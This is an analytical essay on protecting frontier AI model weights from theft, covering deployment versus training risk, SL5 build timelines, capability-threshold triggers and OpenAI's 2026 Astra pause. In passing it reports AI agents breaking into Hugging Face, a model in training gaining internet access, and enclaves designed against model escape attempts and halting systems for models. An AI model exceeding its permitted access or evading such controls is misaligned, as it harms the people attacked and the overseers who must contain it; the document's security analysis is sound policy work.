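Training usually uses one or a few clusters, so the chance of theft per month could well be highest after release, when a popular model runs in many rented data centres. A developer with a limited security budget might therefore prefer to spend it on protecting the deployed model.

Suppose the chance of theft is 0.5% a month during six months of training and internal use, and 2% a month during the year after release, which makes it 23.9% over the whole period. Eliminating the risk before release would lower this only to 21.5%, whereas cutting the monthly risk after release to 0.5% would lower it to 8.6%. With these invented figures, the developer should clearly secure deployment first. Protecting only the training phase would also give a patient attacker a reason to wait for the release.

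Two considerations favour earlier protection. A thief who takes a model before its release gets a longer lead over defenders and competitors, so each theft may do more harm, even though thefts are less likely then. The developer can also limit the exposure that comes with release by delaying the launch or running the model only in its best-protected data centres, but checkpoints are exposed as soon as training begins, and the developer can avoid that only by postponing training.

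METR mentions that keeping an unreleased model's existence or abilities secret gives it some protection, since attackers don't know that it is worth stealing. This probably works better against criminals than against an intelligence agency that has access to a company's messages or staff. Secrecy can also fail by accident. Information about Anthropic's Mythos Preview became public earlier than planned in March 2026 after a mistake in the settings of the company's content management system, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on models that companies use internally.

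### Models that stay inside the company

Companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before deciding whether to release them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), report that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement. Some models are never released. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. Withholding a model from customers doesn't protect its weights, and a model that its developer considers too risky to sell may be especially attractive to steal.

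If a company in the example above used a model internally for the full 18 months and never released it, the chance of theft at 0.5% a month would also be 8.6%. A policy that required protection only at release would cover none of that risk.

These models may also be the most valuable. The SL5 Standard anticipates that, as developers approach fully automated AI research, frontier models will be more valuable for speeding up the developers' own research than for serving customers. The opinion article in The Cipher Brief adds the political risk that foreign hackers could know more about a company's unreleased models than the US government does.

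*Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds of internal model that deserve attention. "Helpful-only" models are not trained to refuse requests, so that testers can measure what a model can do. Researchers also train some models to misbehave so they can study the behaviour, and fine-tune others on dangerous material to find the upper limit of their abilities. Stealing a helpful-only model would save a capable thief little effort, because anyone able to steal a frontier model can probably remove its refusals. But a model trained on specialised biological data could be much more dangerous than the released version, since the thief might have neither the data nor the expertise to repeat the training.

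A company may never test some of these variants, because it mainly evaluates models it intends to release. The essay proposes that companies keep an inventory of internal models and sort them automatically to decide which need full evaluation. RAND allows for the simpler precaution of applying strong measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed.

The essay also recommends protection against at least OC4 operations for internal models riskier than the company's best public one, partly for practical reasons. RAND assumes that commercial models must be online at all times, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. An internal model has far fewer users, so a company can keep it in one place and restrict who can access it. The company would also learn how its staff work under stricter security before extending that security to everything else.

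A model used for AI research needs access to code, data and computing power, all of which create routes for an attacker. The SL5 Standard therefore keeps the weights inside an enclave that runs only tested and approved software. The model can write experiments there, but they run on separate machines with limited privileges. Staff cannot write and run code interactively inside the enclave. That would be a major change for researchers used to working directly on a model, and it is one reason companies may resist applying the standard to the models they use most.

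Outside contractors are another weak point. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic opened the model to selected partners, through access the company had given a contractor. The group was able to use the model, but there is no report that it copied the weights. The incident shows how quickly people will try to reach a restricted model, but it is weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects the weights.

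Public rules have begun to cover this period, though loosely. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* cites the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, in which 16 companies promised to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that California now requires quarterly summaries of companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but that the law does not specify what companies must disclose about those models. A regulator could therefore receive a summary without learning which unreleased models exist or how well the company protects their weights.

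## How long state-level protection takes to build

A developer that wants its protection working before training starts has to know how early to begin building it. The public estimates of how long it takes to reach SL4 and SL5, the security levels meant to stop state attackers, are based on expert judgement, and no SL5 project has been completed to check them against.

### The published estimates

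RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need government help. It warned that some of the work "may require years", but its conclusions did not say how many. RAND's researchers left out measures that needed new science, so most of the time they had in mind would go into engineering and construction. Of the 32 experts they interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 were government security specialists.

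SL4 should take less time than SL5. RAND expects it to require hardware protection at critical points, which may change how developers set up data centres. Thiergart thinks only SL5 needs industry and government to build a solution together.

In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team who runs the research group Palisade, cited a RAND estimate that "some of the R&D" for SL5 might take up to five years. He added that he did not know enough to judge the estimate. An automatically generated summary posted with the talk omits both qualifications and gives five years for SL5 as a whole. Ladish also guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget.

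Thiergart said in May 2025 that the building work had to happen within one to two years and that the effort was "probably about three years late". She based that deadline on how soon she expected human-level AI, not on how long construction takes. At the time, her task force aimed to make SL5 available to American laboratories within three years, or by mid-2028. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which the task force dated March 2026 and posted online in May, sets the target at 2028 or 2029 and says that meeting it "requires starting now".

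Agreement between these estimates is weak confirmation because they are not fully independent. The task force took its definition of SL5 from RAND, and three security executives, from Anthropic, Google Cloud and Google DeepMind, appear in the acknowledgements of both documents.

The companies' past progress offers a rough check. In February 2024, Ladish placed most laboratories between SL2 and SL3. Fifteen months later, Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few working on parts of SL4. The December 2026 Financial Times report put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If these informal assessments are roughly right, the leading developers gained less than one level in almost three years. They were under ordinary commercial pressure, so a determined effort could go faster. However, SL4 and SL5 are much harder than the levels they were working on.

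### Why some items cannot wait

Security features built into chips may have the earliest deadline. An ordinary processor and operating system control the server that holds an AI chip, so an intruder who takes over the server may be able to read the unencrypted weights from the chip's memory. The task force wants chips that block such access themselves, decrypt data only internally, encrypt their links to other chips and prove which software they are running. Manufacturers have to design the necessary circuits before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory, so a developer that asks for these features once a chip is on sale has to wait for a later generation.

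Progress since 2024 suggests that state-level protection takes time to build. In 2024, RAND's experts agreed that confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it, was feasible in the near term but not ready for production. Two years later, the task force found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and that commercial designs did not claim to withstand physical attack. Developers can close one gap without the manufacturer's help by running only bundles of operations they have verified cannot leak data, although this may make the system more complicated to operate.

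The standard's building requirements adapt the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling of these rooms form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and shielding stops radio emissions that a listener could use to reconstruct data. Racks that process the protected weights need a further 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of escaping signals by a factor of ten billion. Builders can include all this in a new hall fairly easily, but in an existing hall they would probably have to shut down and remove the machines first. That would be most expensive when the developer most needed its computing power.

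Suppliers add another delay because the standard extends security conditions to subcontractors and their own suppliers, who must each accept new terms. Inspection on delivery is a poor substitute, since someone who alters a chip during manufacture can install a back door that bypasses every other protection.

Preparing staff may take as long as preparing the equipment. Two authorised people have to be present in a secure zone at all times, so a single zone needs at least nine people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays or illness. Each needs the highest of five clearance levels, which involves verified interviews with the applicant and with referees. Thiergart considers US government clearances too slow for AI companies, while the task force doubts that private vetting is good enough against a leading state.

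A company can hire security staff quickly. According to Ladish, Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people in early 2024. But for SL4, RAND also calls for experience dealing with intelligence agencies, which far fewer people have.

The projects needed for state-level protection can run in parallel, so the slowest one determines when protection is ready. Suppose, for illustration, that suitable chips take 30 months, a building takes 24 and staff vetting takes 12. Finishing the building a year early would still leave the developer waiting 30 months for the chips. RAND generally recommends completing one security level before investing in the next, but it makes an exception for an organisation that must move up several levels within a few years. Such an organisation should start the slowest measures of the higher levels while it is still completing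 the lower ones.

### What a developer can do in months

Other measures depend mainly on the developer's decisions. The developer can gather scattered copies of the weights into a few monitored systems, give fewer people access, route the remaining access through software that makes copying difficult, and hire outside teams to attack its defences. These are among the improvements Bengio and colleagues had in mind when they judged that a coordinated effort could strengthen security fairly quickly. OpenAI's changes in August 2026 also took weeks, at least for part of its work.

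Quick measures can reduce the chance of theft more than a faster build. Suppose the chance of theft is 1% a month during a 30-month build and 0.2% a month afterwards. Over the 30 months, the chance of theft is 26.0%. If the developer finishes the build six months early, the chance falls to 22.4%. If it instead finishes on time but uses quick measures to halve the monthly risk after the first three months, the chance falls to 15.3%.

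The comparison depends on who is attacking. Measures that halve the risk from criminals may barely hinder a state. If they only lower a state's monthly chance of success from 1% to 0.9%, its total chance of success is 24.0%, and the faster build is better. A developer worried mainly about states therefore can't count on quick measures to make up for a late start.

### A calendar for a thirty-month build

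The following calendar illustrates how far models could advance during construction. It assumes that a developer's thirty-month build began in March 2026, the date of the task force's standard. Thirty months is the midpoint of the two to three years that Nevo envisioned for a government-led effort in his proposal, published by the think tank IFP.

The calendar measures progress by task length, the time a skilled person needs for a task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the task lengths for recent models by up to 20%. AISI then estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and Anthropic estimated roughly four months. The calendar uses four months and starts at 16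 hours, the lower bound from METR's March 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Date | Months into the build | Task length | In full-time work |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 0 | 16 hours | Two days |
| September 2026 | 6 | 45 hours | Just over a week |
| March 2027 | 12 | 128 hours | About three weeks |
| September 2027 | 18 | 362 hours | About nine weeks |
| March 2028 | 24 | 1,024 hours | About six months |
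| September 2028 | 30 | 2,896 hours | About seventeen months |

In thirty months, task length doubles seven and a half times, growing about 181-fold. A developer that chose its protection for a model able to do two days' work would have a model able to do more than a year's work by the time it finished building. This result depends heavily on the doubling time. Task length grows about 25-fold, to ten weeks of work, if it doubles every 196 days, and more than 1,200-fold, to almost ten years, if it doubles every 89 days.

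METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so every row after the first extends the trend beyond what METR can measure, and the later rows are not a reliable forecast. The trend also tracks tasks that models complete only half the time. Task length doesn't directly measure what a thief would gain, because a model could improve greatly at ordinary programming without becoming much more useful for weapons. The calendar supports only the claim that a build of this length spans several generations of models, unless progress slows sharply.

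The models that most need protection may arrive before the build is finished. The task force cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's page on the group's work, predicts that on the default path AI research will probably reach the automation thresholds before anyone reaches SL5. In November 2026, eight months into this hypothetical build and 22 months before its end, Anthropic announced that it had met its own automated-research threshold.

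The task force proposes finishing the slow items in advance and postponing the rest. A developer would build the facilities, order suitable chips and train staff early, then switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The institute's page gives a range of three to six months. At the calendar's rate, task length grows 2.8-fold in six months, compared with 181-fold over a full thirty-month build. A developer with a build of that length had to start by mid-2026 to be ready by the end of 2028, and has to start by mid-2027 to be ready by the end of 2029.

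### Whether a crisis effort could be faster

Thirty months could be too long. The task force sets a target for the whole programme but publishes no schedule for its parts, and the target partly reflects how soon its members think the protection will be needed. If the RAND experts who thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker are right, the expensive work is unnecessary and the protection would take much less time to build.

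Governments could remove some delays. They could vet staff using records that private companies cannot see, and provide encryption equipment that only agencies and their contractors can buy. Thiergart suggests exempting secure sites from some building regulations and offering them cheaper power. Nevo proposes that the White House coordinate the effort across the defence, commerce and energy departments and the intelligence agencies.

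A smaller project might also finish sooner. In May 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether developers could run models for users at all under SL5. In August 2026 RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* set out a design for doing this, with strict separation between systems and hardware links that carry data in only one direction. Such a facility would protect finished models, but a developer would still need a secure place to train them. The facility would also still have to be built, though the published design removes some of the research that Ladish was worried about.

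State help would make the least difference to the chips. A government can speed up permits and vetting, but it cannot add circuits to chips that a manufacturer has already made. A crisis effort would probably have to accept existing chips and compensate with guards, shielding and tighter limits on what may leave the building. Thiergart expects such compromises because she thinks there is no time to move the supply chain to the United States. The faster build might therefore fall short of SL5 but could still be much better than SL3.

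### Protection designed for the wrong model

Developers that start early have to choose a design before the threat is clear. The standard's construction rules depend on whether a developer wants to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage, theft of research methods and escape attempts by the model. A developer that builds for the narrower goal may have to rebuild if it later needs the broader one. The task force has also not settled whether the systems that hold weights need their own racks, rooms or buildings, or exactly how much shielding the racks require.

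The standard's main barrier to copying would be a hardware cap on how fast data can leave a weight enclave, so that stealing the whole file takes impractically long. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying 2.8 terabytes of weights would take 324 days, but copying a model a tenth of that size would take only 32. The task force acknowledges that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that staff need.

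Heavier use of the model also makes a low output cap harder to keep. If 10,000 copies each write 50 tokens a second at about four bytes a token, together they produce two megabytes a second, and a cap that high would let the 2.8 terabytes out in about 16 days. The developer could keep the models' intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and send out only results. If results made up a twentieth of the text, the 100-kilobyte cap would be enough. But the enclave would then need room for the computers that process the rest, and the developer has to plan that space years earlier.

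The weights may also be the wrong thing to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that research insights are spread across code, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. If a rival state mainly wants those insights, even a perfect enclave would leave most of these places unprotected.

Whether an early start is worth this risk depends on how likely the developer is to need SL5. Suppose the slow items cost $800 million and are useless if the developer never needs SL5. If it does, it would have to buy them anyway, and having them early avoids $2 billion of expected harm. Starting early is then worthwhile if the chance of needing SL5 is above about 29% ($800 million divided by $2.8 billion). If half the early spending goes on features that later have to be replaced, the benefit shrinks by $400 million to $1.6 billion, and the break-even chance rises to about 33%. With these invented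 figures, the prospect of some wasted work is a fairly weak reason to wait. A serious chance that the design fails to stop the attacker at all would be a much stronger one.

### Whether developers would accept the isolation

One objection to Greenblatt's proposal for an SL5 trigger is that no developer would adopt the measures, however much time it had. It is based on experience in formal security work, where a client asks for a high level of assurance, learns what it takes, refuses, and then installs a much weaker substitute that it describes as equivalent. On this view, AI companies would find either the isolated network or the restrictions on suppliers unacceptable on its own, and even full adoption would not give an 80% chance of keeping weights in use safe from a top-priority state operation for two years.

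Several rules in the standard make refusal plausible. Staff could reach the SL5 network only from secure zones that ban wireless devices, cameras and video calls. Only people with the highest clearance could enter without an escort, so a company would have to either clear many of its researchers to the same level as the people who guard the weights or escort them all day. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that reduce productivity. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible.

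The task force tried to make the rules easier to work under. Thiergart thinks strict compartmentalisation of information would slow companies too much, and that few leading engineers would move to remote data centres. The standard therefore allows secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, connected to the data centres by encrypted lines, and lets researchers experiment more freely outside the weight enclaves. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the standard, though the task force notes that this doesn't imply endorsement. Those staff would not be the only people deciding whether research should slow down.

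Companies accept some isolation when they have a reason to, as OpenAI did when it removed live internet access from frontier training. SL5 requires far more isolation than that, but few AI companies would have volunteered to make even this change a year earlier. A government requirement could also make isolation easier to accept, because a developer would lose less by slowing down if its rivals had to do the same.

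Weak substitutes are the harder part of the objection to answer. Under the standard, a company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify its facilities, and the task force lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. An outside inspector, perhaps from a government agency, would be harder to satisfy with a substitute. Finding and clearing inspectors also takes time, so a developer or government that wants them in 2028 would have to start early.

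A company that rejects isolation today might accept it the week after a state steals one of its models. But unless it had already prepared the buildings, chips and staff, it would spend the next two or three years training more capable models behind the defences that had just failed.

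## Setting the requirement before a training run's results are known

Strong protection takes so long to build that a developer has to choose a security level before the model that needs it exists. The developer knows how much computing power it plans to use and how its last model did in tests, but it has to forecast the rest.

Overall performance is fairly easy to forecast because a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as training computation grows, but particular abilities are harder to predict. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at its High cyber level. OpenAI could have correctly forecast that its next model, Astra, would be better at hacking and still not have known whether to prepare for High or Critical.

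Some rules for choosing a level rely on tests of earlier models or checkpoints. Others use facts a developer knows in advance, such as the size of the training run or the date.

### A safety margin below the threshold

Under a margin rule, the developer strengthens protection while its models are some distance below the capability threshold. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's RSP used a sixfold margin in effective compute, so a model was far enough from the threshold only if a successor with six times its effective compute would still fall short.

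In October 2024, reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic said that its tests in one field were not designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

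The margin is hard to measure because test scores measure only the current model, while the margin concerns a larger model that nobody has trained. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the task about 3% of the time, and one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it about 35% of the time. A developer that tests only the whole task will therefore see little sign of progress until the model is already close to being dangerous.

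Anthropic's staff used a simpler substitute called a yellow line, a test score set below the real threshold. If a model scored above the yellow line, they could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold. An Anthropic employee explained the term in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post about the 2024 revision. Another commenter pointed out a weakness in the company's test of autonomous work, which had only five tasks. Under version 1.0, the threshold was success on more than half of tasks of that type. A model that succeeds on exactly half would pass two or fewer of the five 50% of the time, and so could easily look safe. The commenter suggested that Anthropic may have compensated by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded in one of ten attempts.

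A margin also has to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities. Anthropic conceded that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best from a model, such as having it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, but thought the risk of badly underestimating its models was low. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* disputes this, quoting an earlier evaluation report in which Anthropic expected that it had "substantially under-elicited" a model's abilities. But the post accepts that better testing would probably not have shown that model to be over a threshold.

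### Tests at each fourfold step

Version 1.0 also required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. Version 2.0, published in October 2024, dropped the sixfold margin but kept the fourfold trigger for testing. Anthropic, which had finished its latest round of tests three days late, also extended the three-month interval to six months, saying the shorter one led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing.

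Anthropic replaced the margin with informal forecasts of how much better people would become at drawing out a model's abilities, and of how the model would score on the same tasks in the next round of tests. It hoped to improve these forecasts until it could rely on them for judgements about risk.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full round of tests was due. If it checked after five and a half months and again two months later, more than six months would pass between rounds. This matters little while models are far from a threshold, but it matters when they are close and improving quickly.

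Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth in effective compute a year gives a rough idea of how much warning these rules provide. At an annual growth factor g, the time for a K-fold increase is:

months = 12 × ln K / ln g

With g = 35, a fourfold step takes about 4.7 months and a sixfold margin gives about six months' warning.

A developer gets six months of warning if a test places the model exactly at the edge of the margin. If the test places it slightly further away, the developer carries on as before until the next test, which comes after a fourfold increase. By then the model is only about 1.5-fold below the threshold and will cross it in 1.4 months. Anthropic aimed to finish its tests and decide within about a month of reaching each step, which would leave about eleven days before the model crosses the threshold.

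The margin therefore has to cover growth between tests, during the month of testing, and during the lead time for the protection. The table shows how large the margin would have to be at 35-fold growth a year.

| Lead time of the protection | Growth in effective compute over that time | Margin that also covers a fourfold step and a month of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (switching to SL5 when the buildings, chips and staff are ready) | 6-fold | 32-fold |
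| 12 months | 35-fold | 190-fold |
| 30 months (a full SL5 build, as in the earlier calendar) | 7,200-fold | 39,000-fold |

A 32-fold margin is demanding but conceivable. A 7,200-fold margin would require a developer to judge how far it is from the threshold by testing a model two and a half years older than the one that will cross it. Anthropic could not do this confidently for a sixfold margin. A developer can therefore use tests to decide when to switch on protection it has already prepared, but not when to start building it.

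These numbers change if the growth rate is wrong. Anthropic defined effective compute by a model's performance after pretraining, so the fourfold step leaves out later improvements. It had no measure for those, so it used a six-month clock. Excluding those improvements lowers its growth estimate from 35-fold to about 11.8-fold a year. At that rate, a fourfold step would take 6.7 months, longer than the six-month clock.

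Progress could also speed up. At twice the average pace, which is roughly Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a fourfold step takes 2.3 months and a sixfold margin gives three months' warning, so rules with a fixed ratio give the least time when models are improving fastest.

Effective compute also grows unevenly, mostly during large training runs. Suppose a developer's last model was sixfold below the threshold, and it starts a 12-week run with sixteen times that model's effective compute. If effective compute grows steadily during the run, the new model reaches the fourfold step after three weeks and crosses the threshold after four and a half. Tests that start at the fourfold step and take a month would finish in the eighth week, after the model had crossed the threshold, unless the developer stopped training to wait for them. The pretraining pause in version 2.2 would not have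 helped, because it applied only after an earlier model had been found to need ASL-3 security.

### Treating an unresolved result as a crossing

Tests sometimes fail to show whether a model is dangerous. When that happened, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic expected there might be a substantial period when models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. It first applied ASL-3 protections on this basis in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4.

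This rule gives the developer a reason to improve its tests, because poor ones cost it money. If protection were required only after proof of danger, a developer could save money by testing badly.

However, "cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability. If a model turns out not to be dangerous, the upgrade was wasted, so the upgrade is worth its cost only when:

q × (harm avoided if the model is dangerous) > C

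Here q is the probability that the model is dangerous and C is the cost of the upgrade. In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, a $400 million upgrade avoids $600 million of expected harm, so it is worthwhile only if q is above 67%. If the upgrade would avoid $4 billion, a q of 10% is enough. A developer that upgrades whenever it has any doubt is assuming that the harm is very large. That assumption is reasonable for a pandemic weapon but harder to defend for every capability on a company's list.

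A rule that requires stronger protection unless tests rule out a capability threshold may also stop distinguishing between models. In February 2026 Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. If tests can no longer clear any new model, every new model gets the stronger protection, and the developer might as well have planned for that from the beginning.

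OpenAI took a step in this direction before it had a result. Bloomberg's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the company was assuming new models could pose a high risk. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cyber ability in February 2026, just under two months after the assumption became public. That is enough time to add software controls but far too little to build a new data centre.

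### Triggers that need no test result

A training-compute trigger requires protection for any model trained with more than a certain number of operations. The developer knows how many operations a run will use before it begins, and a regulator can compare that number with the developer's chips and electricity use. The EU AI Act of 2024 uses such a trigger, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under the Act, depends on legal compute thresholds, but its Preparedness Framework does not.

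The same number of training operations produces a more capable model every year. Anthropic estimates that better algorithms multiply effective compute by 2.8 a year and improvements after training multiply it by 3, or 8.4 together. If a model trained with 10²⁷ operations needs SL4 now, one trained with about 1.2 × 10²⁶ would need it a year later, and one trained with about 1.4 × 10²⁵ a year after that. A legislature would have to lower a compute trigger more than eightfold every year to keep up. The trigger could also miss distilled models, because distillation can give a small model abilities that its own training compute doesn't reflect.

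A developer can also apply one standard to the whole company, regardless of each model's capability. Then nobody has to classify each checkpoint or experimental variant, and a model that proves more capable than expected is already protected. Since July 2026 OpenAI has moved towards such rules for its research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before release. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a report on the company's system for halting models, every task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. If the halting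 system fails, it blocks all requests from frontier research until it is working again.

These rules mainly limit what models can do, but a company could also set one weight security standard for all its models. Its weaker models would then get more protection than they need. The extra cost is small if those models already run on the same machines as the strong ones, and large if researchers have to move routine experiments into a secure building. The company would still have to forecast how capable its strongest model will be while the standard is in force, but only once every few years instead of for every run.

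Anthropic adopted part of this approach in version 3.0 of its policy. The policy's public goals apply to the whole company, and Anthropic plans to publish Risk Reports covering all its models together every three to six months. Each report will show how well the weights are protected at that time, but it won't by itself require stronger protection by the next one.

Fixed dates work best for the security measures that take longest to put in place. A chip designer or building contractor can plan around a date, but not easily around a threshold that a model may or may not cross next year. Outsiders can also check whether the developer met the date without seeing confidential test results. The SL5 task force's target of 2028 or 2029 is one such date, but it rests on a single forecast made years in advance. If models improve faster than expected, a company could meet its date after the protection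 was already needed.

A developer therefore needs more than one rule. It can use dates or planned training compute to decide when to order chips, put up buildings and vet staff, revising those dates or compute levels as forecasts change. It can then use tests with a margin to decide when to turn on the restrictions that slow research. The task force expects turning them on to take three to six months, which is close to the most warning that a sixfold margin can give.

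### OpenAI's pause over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the most detailed public example of a developer acting on an unresolved test result. Because its Preparedness Framework covers Critical models during development, the company could not wait until launch to decide.

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and it announced this the next day. It paused work on its Astra model that fell short of its stricter requirements and began introducing isolated test environments, tighter limits on networks and tools, and stronger weight protection. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

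The slowdown was larger than this finding alone would have caused. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had already paused running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning also followed the break-in, so it is hard to tell how much work OpenAI would have stopped because of "cannot rule out" if the break-in had not happened.

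On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement learning run it had held back, though it continued to delay some smaller experiments. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had a perfect score on a benchmark of building attacks from known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in Chrome's V8 engine. During this test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also built a complete attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file.

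Twenty-five days passed between the first announcement and the declaration. If OpenAI had waited for certainty, it would have spent those days developing a Critical model under the old controls. The precaution was correct in this case, but we can't tell from one case how often "cannot rule out" would be a false alarm.

The Astra case is less informative about weight theft. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI identifies two ways in which a model like this could cause severe cyber harm, through malicious users and through its own unauthorised actions. Weight theft fits neither, because OpenAI could not monitor a thief's use of the model or stop the stolen copy. OpenAI had announced stronger weight protection on 7 August without specifying which attackers it was meant to withstand. Measures introduced in a few weeks are very unlikely to have reached SL4 or SL5, and the Financial Times report of December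 2026 still placed OpenAI at or just below SL3.

The incidents also continued despite the security controls. In September a model in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months. The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in finding and exploiting flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that the model had helped build working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, including 588 that were previously unknown. Deciding to treat it as Critical should have been easier because Astra had already reached that level, and uncertainty is greatest for the first model to approach a threshold.

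OpenAI has since proposed a common measure for future thresholds. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, called for developers to show adequate safeguards before building models beyond agreed limits. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the two suggested tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of four means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

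A developer can measure perplexity throughout pretraining and extrapolate it to a larger run, which is difficult with a test of hacking. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The first proposed threshold concerns whether developers can monitor their models, so companies that adopt it will still need a separate rule for weight security.

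### Protecting too early and too late

A developer that protects its weights too early takes on security measures that its models don't yet need, and it bears most of the burden itself through spending and slower research. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports a spokesperson's statement that the company would not pass this cost on directly to customers but expects them to wait longer for new models. OpenAI also warned that its release safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including by people defending computer systems. Weight security mostly spares customers these interruptions because it restricts the developer's own staff and machines.

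Early protection can slow safety work. In August, OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment research to its new environments, which implies that some of it had been held up. If early protection causes a more careful developer to fall behind, the public may also end up relying on a less careful one.

Securing a model's weights too late mainly harms people outside the company, who have no say in the decision. If the weights are stolen, the developer loses some of its lead but can go on selling its model, while the victims of a resulting weapon or cyberattack cannot undo the damage. A developer can also relax security that proves unnecessary, but it cannot get back a stolen copy.

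A simple model shows how far ahead a developer should aim. Let E be the cost of each month in which protection is ready before a model needs it, and L the cost of each month in which a model needs protection that isn't ready. The total expected cost is lowest if the developer aims for the date at which:

probability that a model has already crossed the threshold = E / (E + L)

With hypothetical values of $20 million for E and $80 million for L, the developer should be ready by the date when there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. The most likely crossing date would be too late. But a developer that counts only a tenth of the harm, because the rest falls on others, would set L at $8 million and wait until the chance reached 71%.

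Suppose the developer's forecast gives a 20% chance of crossing within 16 months and a 71% chance within 30 months, and the security takes 30 months to build. A developer that counts only its own losses would start today and consider itself on time. If it counted everyone's losses, it should have started 14 months ago. Both calculations use the same forecast, so better tests would not settle which start date is right.

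A developer that is already late can still protect the public by stopping before its models become dangerous and waiting until the protection is ready. The company then bears the consequences of its own delay, as OpenAI partly did in August and September. OpenAI cited the competitive harm from its September pause as a reason for common standards, so that companies that take precautions would not lose ground to rivals that don't. Without such standards, a developer that estimates L honestly is at a disadvantage.

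Some developers accept a smaller delay in advance. Anthropic postponed pretraining by six weeks, partly to improve weight security, and told TechCrunch that the postponement was independent of any security incident, according to InfoCom. At 35-fold growth a year, effective compute increases about 1.5-fold in six weeks. Six weeks is enough to finish protection that is nearly ready, but a developer that has yet to order its chips would need to wait about twenty times as long.

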